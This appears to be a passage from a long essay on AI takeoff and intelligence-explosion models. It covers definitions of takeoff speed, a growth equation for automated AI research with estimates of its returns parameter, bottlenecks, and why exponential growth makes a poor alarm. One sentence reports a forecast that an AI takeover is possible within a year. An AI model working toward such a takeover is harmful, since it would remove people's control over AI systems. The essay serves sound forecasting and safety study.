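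Hanson's scenario is gradual only by comparison, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. The more important disagreement is whether the explosion is local, inside one project, or global.

### Bostrom's durations

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes these categories and describes the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has occurred as generally ambiguous.

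The categories describe only how long a takeoff lasts, not what happens before it or what shape the curve has. The invented company's year of monthly doublings would count as a moderate takeoff if it covered the whole distance from human level to far beyond. A fast takeoff would be almost impossible to follow from outside. Someone who tested the best systems every month would have one result from before it and one from after, and could not tell a steep smooth climb from a single jump. The same person would collect hundreds of results during a slow takeoff.

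To time a takeoff, an observer also has to know when it starts and ends. Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds offers clearer endpoints. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. Fixing the weights at 2020 keeps the percentage comparable over time, even as AI takes over old work and people move to new work. Observers must still judge what AI could do, because companies may take years to adopt a system that is already good enough.

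### Christiano's doublings

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines takeoff by world output, which avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Output doubles in eight years if it grows about 9% a year, in four years at 19%, in two years at 41% and in one year at 100%.

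Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore build a slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already transform the world. He granted that nuclear weapons were a large exception. If he is right, growth will climb through each of these rates, and the world will look very strange well before the most powerful systems arrive. In a fast takeoff, output would double within a year without first doubling over four years, and an observer could be sure of this only after the year ended.

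This definition concerns the amount of warning, so a takeoff can count as "slow" even if output approaches infinity at a finite date. On the simple hyperbola, for example, an eight-year doubling is followed by doublings of four years, two years and one year.

AI Impacts applied the same rule to estimates of world output going back to prehistory. For every doubling, it checked whether output had already doubled within a period four times as long. It found two exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years before 3000 BC without having doubled in any earlier 4,000-year period. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, apparently without having doubled in any earlier 24,000-year period. The ancient records are sparse, especially for the earlier case. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception, so a fast takeoff would break a pattern that has held for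 about 5,000 years.

However, world output may be a poor measure of takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, argues that AI could improve gradually for years but hardly affect the economy until it was close to transformative, at which point output would jump.

A reply to the post shows when this would happen. Suppose AI can fully replace human work, so its output adds to human output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to match human output, so the total had already doubled and the takeoff was slow. If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would come when AI output went from an eighth of human output to ten eighths. In the four years before that, AI would have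 added only about 12% to the total. The objection therefore holds if AI output more than triples each year.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. At its recent growth rate of about 3% a year, world output takes more than twenty years to double. If a takeover came within those six to twelve months, there would have been no four-year doubling of output beforehand to warn of it.

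### Years of progress in months

A more recent definition returns to AI progress itself. It comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a large speedup in AI progress, caused by AI, that fits years of advances into months or less. At ten times today's pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks. The paper uses an estimate that software improvements alone now double training efficiency roughly every four and a half months. At ten times that pace, efficiency would double about every two weeks.

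The threshold of compressing years of progress into months is loose, because it covers both a threefold speedup (two years of progress in eight months) and a 24-fold speedup (two years in one month). Chan and colleagues admit that a precise test remains future work.

Like Good's 1962 definition of "explosive", this one compares two rates, so a single lasting jump in the pace of progress would meet its literal wording. But for an explosion driven by software alone, the paper also requires self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in computing power or human labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes this requirement the definition. Self-sustaining acceleration is hard to check because companies keep buying chips and hiring people, so an observer has to work out how much of any speedup came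 from AI.

Before the explosion, AI systems would produce a growing share of research contributions while the pace of progress stayed near its old trend. During the explosion, progress would speed up. For example, algorithms would become more efficient at a faster rate. Afterwards, progress would slow as it approached physical and computational limits, with AI far more capable than at the start.

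Outsiders might see these stages late because companies use their new systems internally first. Chan and colleagues note that much of the relevant data exists only inside those companies, so they want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much AI research is automated and how fast AI is progressing.

### Three loops with different delays

How quickly AI progress could be compressed depends on which part of AI development the machines are improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops.

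In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other software, which produces better AI. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes roughly three months, although fine-tuning an existing model is much quicker. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and print a stock of chips, which takes many months. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories, and a new factory takes years to build.

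These delays determine each loop's generation time, which is how long one full turn takes. Suppose each turn makes AI ten times as capable. In a year, capability then grows 10,000-fold if the delay is three months, tenfold if it is one year, and a little over twofold if it is three years. AI might shorten the delays, for instance by finding quicker ways to build factories. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero.

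Forethought expects AI to automate software work first, then chip technology and finally chip production, with each feedback loop still running when the next begins. A software explosion needs only the first loop and could be the most sudden. An AI-technology explosion also needs the chip technology loop, and a full-stack explosion needs all three. Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% for the full stack. These are rough judgements that ignore human obstacles such as regulation. In Tadepalli's simulations, a software explosion occurred 49% of the time.

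The kinds of explosion would also look different from outside. A software explosion could happen inside a few companies without new buildings or machines, while a full-stack explosion would show up in factory construction and chip shipments. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and only later reaches doubling times of months or less, so its early years would look like ordinary progress. In another, software improves rapidly, then slows after a gain equivalent to about a thousand times more computing power. The slower hardware loops take over later, so an observer during the lull might wrongly conclude that the explosion was over.

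| Definition | Quantity to watch | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge: singularity | Intelligence compared with the human level; success of forecasts | Greater-than-human intelligence; existing models fail |
| Yudkowsky: local takeoff | Lead of one AI project over all others | No number given |
| Hanson: global takeoff | World output | Doubling time of about a month |
| Bostrom: duration | Time from human level to far beyond | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries |
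| Davidson: automation | Share of 2020 cognitive tasks that AI could automate | Time from 20% to 100% |
| Christiano: doublings | World output | Slow if a complete four-year doubling precedes the first one-year doubling |
| Chan and colleagues: compression | AI progress compared with its pace without the AI-driven speedup | Years of progress in months or less |
| Tadepalli: self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress with computing power and human labour held fixed | Progress keeps speeding up |

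## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

Good's argument needs each step to be quick and the gains not to shrink too fast from one machine to the next, but he put no numbers on either. Solomonoff (1985) made an early attempt to supply them in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In Ord's retelling, AI takes over the research behind Moore's law, the trend for computing speed to double at regular intervals. The first doubling takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the last, because the AIs doing the research run on the faster computers. As in Chalmers's example, infinitely many steps fit into four years.

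This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each took twice as much as the last, the researchers' added speed would only offset the extra work, and every doubling would take two years. If each took three times as much, the first four doublings would take 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.75 years. So progress accelerates only if the researchers speed up faster than the research gets harder.

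In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the same question as one about returns, asking how much extra thinking power an AI gains by investing its thinking power in better AI. To show how much can depend on one number, he describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The number, k, is how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average by splitting uranium atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's team brought k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

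Yudkowsky then sketches three possibilities for AI. In a "fizzle", returns are poor. For example, if performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested, an AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back 6.908 units, and reinvesting those raises the return only to 6.915. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of a world economy that has grown roughly exponentially for decades. In an "explosion", returns are high. Yudkowsky's evidence for this case is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admits this is a great oversimplification.

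The reactor also shows that a loop's speed matters separately from its gain. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, and Fermi's reaction would have died out without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same k, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

### The growth equation

Most recent models of the AI loop borrow an equation from the economics of innovation. Chan and colleagues use this version:

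dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labour. Lambda (λ) is how strongly research effort raises progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Beta (β) is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that yearly percentage halves each time software quality doubles.

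As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Full automation closes the loop. Suppose A measures efficiency, meaning how little computing power an AI system needs for a given job. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Replacing E in the equation and collecting the constants into a single one, c, gives the form that Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use:

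dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the growth exponent. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if ε is positive and exponential if ε is zero, and it fades if ε is negative.

Researchers usually report a ratio instead, the returns parameter r = λ/β, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. (Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β.) If r is above 1, which is the same condition as a positive ε, each doubling of research improves the software by more than the next doubling requires. The loop therefore has a phase transition at r = 1, where a small change in an underlying quantity switches it from fading to accelerating.

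This equation describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not their intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Chan and colleagues show that the same equation covers gains in capability if research output rises in proportion to capability, but they call that assumption potentially questionable.

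### A worked example

Chan and colleagues average published estimates from three fields of AI and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39 and r is 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the time training efficiency now takes to double. The table compares this case with steady growth and with a fading loop in which r is 0.7 and β is still 1.01. All times are in months.

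| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second doubling | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Third doubling | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Fourth doubling | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| Tenth doubling | 0.4 | 4.5 | 29.8 |
| All ten doublings | 17.7 | 45 | 138 |

In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months, because 4.5 divided by (1 − 0.763) is 19. After about 17 months, the growth rate is ten times its starting rate, and the software is about 370 times better. Steady growth would have made it 14 times better by then.

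In the fading case, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before. The software still becomes a thousand times better in eleven and a half years, and about 2,000 times better before its growth rate falls to a tenth of the starting value. A fading loop could therefore still change the world a great deal, but people would have more warning.

The λ of 1.40 in this example is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while the standard theory caps λ at 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Setting λ to 1 and β to 0.72 keeps r the same, and the loop still accelerates, but ε falls to 0.28 and the infinity comes at about 26 months instead of 19. So r determines whether the loop accelerates, but r alone doesn't determine how abruptly.

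### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has observed a fully automated loop, so researchers estimate r from the years when people did the research. If research effort and software efficiency each grow by a steady percentage every year, the extra effort is exactly offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Then r in the equation equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles twice in the time that effort doubles once, r is 2.

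Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, made this comparison with data from several fields. The efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. For image recognition, estimates of the doubling time ranged from 9 to 16 months. They concluded that efficiency probably grew faster than the number of researchers, which puts r above 1.

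They also separate two effects of automation: an initial jump in the pace of progress and any acceleration that follows. The jump would come because a company could run far more AI researchers than it employs people. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a day of research takes an AI system roughly 500,000 tokens. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, assuming expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. The jump would happen even if r were below 1, but whether progress then accelerates depends on r.

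The averages in the worked example come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling, and compared it with estimates of software progress in each field. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals for computer vision (0.727 to 2.094) and reinforcement learning (0.380 to 2.708) include values on both sides of 1, so the loop could fade or accelerate in either field. The interval for language models (1.069 to 3.212) lies entirely above 1.

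Even that last result gives little information about timing. With β at 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the infinity is about eight years away at the bottom of the language-model interval and less than six months away at the top.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in their data. A count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe much to computer vision research. The method also relies on average growth rates and assumes that software progress has been constant. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some inventions, such as the transformer architecture, help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the apparent software progress may come from greater computing power, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most of the estimates leave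 out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r without counting papers, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight in research effort. With training efficiency growing about threefold a year, r is roughly 0.96, this time just below the threshold of 1.

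### Harder ideas and strong claims

Thorstad objects that good ideas get harder to find, and that predicting a long period of accelerating growth requires unusually strong evidence.

There is plenty of evidence that ideas get harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, it has taken far more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. But the growth equation already includes this effect as β. In the worked example, a fixed team's percentage gains halve with every doubling of software quality, yet the loop accelerates because the workforce doubles too. The evidence shows that β is positive, but to rule out acceleration, Thorstad would have to show that β exceeds λ.

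The demand for strong evidence is harder to meet. Li and colleagues recall a 1960 paper in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues wrote a month before that date, when it was clear that the forecast was wrong. Eth and Davidson's efficiency data for AI cover little more than a decade, and the equation they and others use was designed for economies that grow by a few percent a year. Estimates of r on both sides of 1 make an explosion a serious possibility, but they fall well short of Thorstad's standard.

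### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and for their experiments. In a software explosion the number of chips hardly grows, so millions of new AI researchers might have to share the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put computing power and labour into one formula and estimated how well one can replace the other.

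They got opposite answers from two versions of the formula. In one, labour can substitute for computing power, and the loop can keep going. The other assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. In that version, research needs labour and computing power in nearly fixed proportions, which makes a software explosion impossible whatever the value of r. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this limit by themselves, because they improve the largest training runs as much as they improve the experiments.

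Ho and Whitfill consider a case in between, where extra labour always helps but contributes only a third of the total effect. This fraction comes from how AI companies divide their research budgets between people and computing power. It reduces every estimate of r to a third of its value. The highest central estimate drops from 1.9 to about 0.6, so the loop fades in all three fields.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing power experiments need in the past and could keep doing so. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones, and some improvements may need no experiments at all. Chan and colleagues think these workarounds are plausible but want more data.

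This objection is stronger than the one about harder ideas, because a reasonable correction to the existing estimates would bring r below 1, while the replies describe only what might be possible. Ho and Whitfill propose testing it directly by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and measuring how much less those with small budgets discover.

### Efficiency and capability

The growth equation also implies that, if only the total amount of research labour matters, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model that separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

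Automating more research tasks can't make up for a lack of progress in AI efficiency, or the reverse. If people still have to do tasks that take up a tenth of the time on a research project, the project can go only ten times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. If AI can do every task but its efficiency never improves, a fixed number of chips can run only a fixed AI workforce. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find, just as it would for a fixed team of people. Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and the loop accelerates indefinitely only if both are above 1.

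Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by comparing growth rates, as Ho and Whitfill do. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and an earlier study attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting estimate of the returns for capability is 3.45.

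By these figures, capability is well above its threshold and efficiency is barely above its own. The uncertainty is large, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both passed in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, while efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The simulations are more useful for showing that efficiency growth is what to measure next. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

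The 60% figure is uncertain because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, while real research often isn't. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so meeting its thresholds is necessary for a software explosion but may not be sufficient.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a wider loop, in which progress in one research field helps others and the economy spends part of its growing output on more research. These links can offset diminishing returns within a single field. Chan and colleagues cite the result as evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, as long as automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research.

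### Work that cannot be split up

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that λ cannot be fixed, because doubling the researchers would then always speed up progress by the same factor, however many there already were. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, and some of these steps have to wait for others.

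Some calculations in an AI training run depend on earlier ones, and more chips don't shorten that chain. A million AI researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. These constraints limit how many researchers can usefully work at any given time. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, can raise the limit, but developing them takes research too.

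How the loop develops depends on how fast the limit rises. If the limit rises as fast as the number of researchers, it has no effect. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology improves, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. We cannot tell from the old estimates of r which case applies, because they come from a time when researchers were scarce. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

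### The time for one turn

The growth equation assumes that each improvement immediately contributes to the next, but training a leading model can take three months or more. In the worked example, the third doubling takes less time than that. The equation also implies infinitely many cycles of improvement before month 19, while only six three-month training runs fit into that period.

Suppose a company upgrades its AI researchers once every three months, and everything else in the example stays the same. Under the original equation, the software is about 1,900 times better at month 18 than at the start. With the three-month delay, it is only 18 times better, hardly more than the 16-fold gain from steady doubling every 4.5 months. The delayed loop still accelerates and reaches a 1,900-fold improvement around month 30, but it never reaches infinity.

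Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay has this consequence in a similar model. In the long run, the number of doublings completed so far grows by a factor of r during each delay. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, it would grow by 39% every three months. That is doubly exponential growth. (The same paper also lets discoveries arrive at random times, which leaves the threshold at r = 1.)

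Ord's theorem applies to any loop that improves in separate steps, even if the time per step changes. Growth becomes infinite at a finite date only if the steps shorten so fast that infinitely many take a finite total time, and their gains add up without limit. If only finitely many steps fit before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, the total on that date is finite. If infinitely many steps fit and their gains add up without limit, capability passes every finite level before that date.

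One of Ord's examples shows how little the size of each gain matters. The first turn of the loop takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Each turn multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth turn takes it to a number with 620 digits. Yet there is no singularity, because the total time (one year plus a half plus a third and so on) grows without limit.

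In the other loop, turn number n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less. The gains shrink, with the first turn adding 1 to A, the second a half, the third a third, and so on. But they add up without limit, and all the turns together take about 101 years, so A becomes infinite at the end of that time.

The theorem rules out singular growth if each turn takes at least some minimum time, even a second. Ord considers such a minimum very likely. An AI system can already rewrite the software around it in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out if the model itself stayed the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient training to shorten the turns, and Chan and colleagues note that a company can also improve an existing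 model without retraining it. Both would speed up the loop considerably, but a full turn would still take some time.

The same reasoning limits what measurements can prove, because whether growth is singular depends on how the loop behaves all the way to infinity, and slow progress at one stage can be made up for later. Ord concludes that a measured r above 1 over some period is only limited evidence for an explosion.

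### From human speed to machine speed

If generation times can fall a long way but not to zero, Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises, making growth super-exponential. Once generation times are about as short as they can get, the growth rate stops rising and capability grows exponentially again, now at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

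If each turn of the loop doubles capability, and automation shortens a turn from twelve months to one, capability goes from doubling once a year to doubling once a month. The growth rate rises only during the transition, and the rise slows towards the end. An observer who fitted a hyperbola to the middle of the transition would wrongly predict that capability would become infinite at a finite date.

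The second exponential phase depends on each turn multiplying capability by about the same factor. Ord finds this plausible but doesn't claim to have shown it. If the factor kept growing, as it does in the example with three-month upgrades, growth would keep accelerating even after the turns had become as short as they could get. If each turn added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear.

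The ceiling is just as uncertain. It could come from the limits of intelligence itself, but Ord lists several other limits that might come first, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and a shortage of data on subjects that people rarely write about. Two explosions that began the same way could therefore end at very different levels.

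## The proposal to watch for exponential growth in complexity

If a self-improvement loop changes its behaviour when r crosses 1, an observer might hope to see the change from outside. One very simple proposal is to treat a takeoff as a phase transition, choose a number that stands for the complexity or capability of AI systems, plot it over time, and take the start of exponential growth as the alarm. The observer would not have to define intelligence, look inside any company or estimate λ and β. Epidemiologists spot new outbreaks in much the same way, when case counts begin to double at regular intervals.

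### Where the idea comes from

Several writers supplied parts of this proposal, though none put it in quite this form. The best known is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. His *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argues that evolution, in both technology and living things, uses the results of each stage to produce the next. The rate of progress therefore rises exponentially, and so does the power of its methods. The "order" of the information, meaning how well it fits a purpose such as survival, also increases. But Kurzweil did not treat the start of exponential growth as a warning, because he thought it had started with life itself. His Singularity is the nearly vertical part of the curve, and he grants that growth rates stay finite there and that the curve has no mathematical break.

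The physicist Theodore Modis tried to measure complexity using 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) assumes that all the milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it added multiplied by the wait until the next one. A milestone followed by a 50-year wait therefore added twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year wait. Kurzweil used the list as evidence that a singularity was coming, but Modis thinks complexity is now at its peak and will soon decline.

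The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list at about the same time, called its entries phase transitions, and plotted how many occurred per year. Korotayev (2018) compared the two lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* and found that Modis and Panov had no sources in common.

Two later proposals concern AI directly. Kraikivski (2019), in *Seeding the Singularity for A.I*, suggests an experiment with programs that learn, acquire new skills and copy themselves, starting from about the intelligence of bacteria. People would supply only the initial rules and computing resources. They could then see whether intelligence grew steadily, exploded, or rose in jumps separated by stagnation. The experiment would still need a numerical measure of intelligence, which Kraikivski doesn't provide. Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, asks forecasters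 to look for measurable precursors of a phase transition in AI capability, and to state in advance which observations would prove them wrong.

### Phase transitions and critical points

In a phase transition, a small change in one quantity switches a whole system from one kind of behaviour to another. Hot iron cools smoothly, for example, but it can hold magnetism of its own only below about 770 °C. Physicists call the temperature the control parameter and 770 °C the critical point. The strength of the magnetism is the order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of the critical point and rises from zero on the other.

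In an epidemic, the control parameter is the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The critical point is R = 1, and the order parameter is the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. If R is 0.9, a single case leads to about ten cases in all, which is close to 0% of a large city. If R is 1.1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 18% of people, and if R is 2 it reaches about 80%, assuming people mix evenly and nobody starts out immune. In a nuclear reactor, k plays the same role as R.

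For AI research the control parameter is r, and its effective value depends on how much of the work AI does as well as on how hard research is. Suppose AI carries a share s of the weight in research effort, and the human part of the effort stays constant. The growth equation then gives an effective r of s × r. With r at 1.39, as in the worked example, the loop begins to accelerate when s passes 72%. The same arithmetic applies to epidemics, where an infection with an R of 1.39 stops spreading once fewer than 72% of people can still catch it.

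| System | Control parameter | Below 1 | Exactly 1 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | R, infections per case | Cases die out | Cases hold steady | Cases grow exponentially at first |
| Reactor | k, new neutrons per neutron | Reaction dies out | Reaction holds steady | Neutrons grow exponentially |
| Automated AI research | Effective r | Growth fades | Growth is exponential | Growth accelerates |

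The table shows that the proposal has a basic fault, because someone waiting for exponential growth could miss the crossing of the critical point altogether. In an epidemic, crossing that point turns decline into exponential growth, because each case leads to about the same number of new cases however many people are already ill. In automated AI research, software improves on both sides of the critical point, but each doubling takes longer than the last below it and less time above it. Exponential growth occurs only if r is exactly 1, which is why economists, as Ord notes, call it a "knife-edge" case.

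A phase transition also does not have to involve fast growth. A reader made this point to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, arguing that phase transitions concern changes in the rules by which a system's parts coordinate, and Kelly agreed that he had confused the two ideas. AI could reorganise how companies or governments work without test scores rising any faster, and a plot of growth rates would not show the change.

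### When the alarm would work

Exponential growth is good evidence of a self-sustaining loop if nothing else can cause it. When a new infection appears in a closed population, every later case comes from an earlier one. If cases keep doubling, R, the average number of people each case infects, must be above 1.

Now suppose that travellers also bring the disease in. Let R be only 0.5, and let the number of infected travellers double in every generation of the disease, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The number of cases in each generation, counting both travellers and the people infected by the previous generation, is then 1, 2.5, 5.3, 10.6 and 21.3. This growth is almost exponential, but the outbreak would die out if infected travellers stopped coming.

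Kraikivski's experiment comes closest to the closed population, provided that nobody adds computing power or improves the code after the start. Even then, exponential growth in the number of programs would not by itself be an intelligence explosion. Computer worms, which Kraikivski mentions as proof that programs can already copy themselves, can multiply exponentially while every copy has the same abilities. Such growth would show that the copying sustains itself.

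### Growth that people and money drove

AI development resembles the outbreak with travellers. People do research, and companies buy more chips every year, so the measures can grow exponentially even when AI contributes little, as training efficiency did between 2012 and 2023.

Computing hardware has an even longer history. Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote in 2001. An alarm set for exponential growth would have gone off before anyone built an electronic computer. Even a stricter alarm that required the doubling time to shrink would have gone off while people were still in charge of the design work.

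Measures of civilization as a whole have the same problem, because they also show exponential growth that can be explained without self-improving machines. *Life Before Earth* (2013) warns against predicting a singularity from a single technology and favors broader indicators of "functional complexity". It estimates that the functional complexity of human civilization doubles every 15 to 25 years.

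Rising investment can make the percentage growth rate itself increase. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, starts with a loop in which better computers help people learn how to build computers, and this knowledge, W, leads to better computers. If the resources spent on computing stay constant, then dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant, and knowledge grows exponentially. If the resources, N, also grow, then dW/dt = cNW. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is then cN, which doubles whenever N doubles.

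Suppose that knowledge doubles every eight years and spending doubles every two. After two years the doubling time of knowledge is down to four years, and after four years it is down to two. If spending keeps growing like this, knowledge grows doubly exponentially, but the extra acceleration comes from the increases in spending and stops when spending stops growing.

Steady exponential growth doesn't rule out an approaching explosion either. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) describes growth in both AI and the economy as apparently exponential, and calls this fully consistent with a model in which AI later reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth therefore has little value as an alarm, because it can appear whether or not a takeoff is coming.

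### Why an exponential has no knee

The proposal also asks the observer to find a starting point. The apparent bend in an exponential, often called its "knee", moves with the endpoint of the graph, and a simple calculation shows why there is no real one. Write the curve as A(t) = A₀e^(kt). Moving forward by s years gives

A(t + s) = A₀e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) × A(t)

Because the factor e^(ks) doesn't depend on t, the curve seen s years later is the same curve with every height multiplied by one constant. Relabelling the vertical axis removes the difference. If the curve had a knee today, it would also have one on every other date.

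In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in The Technium responding to Kurzweil, Kelly concluded that the steep part of any exponential curve always seems to be just about now. He imagines Benjamin Franklin plotting the pace of major events in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was happening then. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that his metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon, beyond which it is hard to see, and not to a point of infinity. This defends his use of the word "singularity", but it doesn't give an observer a date to look for on the curve.

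Kelly's argument is correct for exponentials, but the chart he used to illustrate it shows hyperbolic growth. Korotayev fitted curves to the milestones behind one of Kurzweil's charts and found that the number of milestones per year is about 2.05 divided by the years left until 2029. Panov's list gives nearly the same formula, but it becomes infinite in 2027. Both fits explain more than 99.8% of the variation. Unlike an exponential, a hyperbola has one special date, when it becomes infinite, and shifting the curve in time moves that date.

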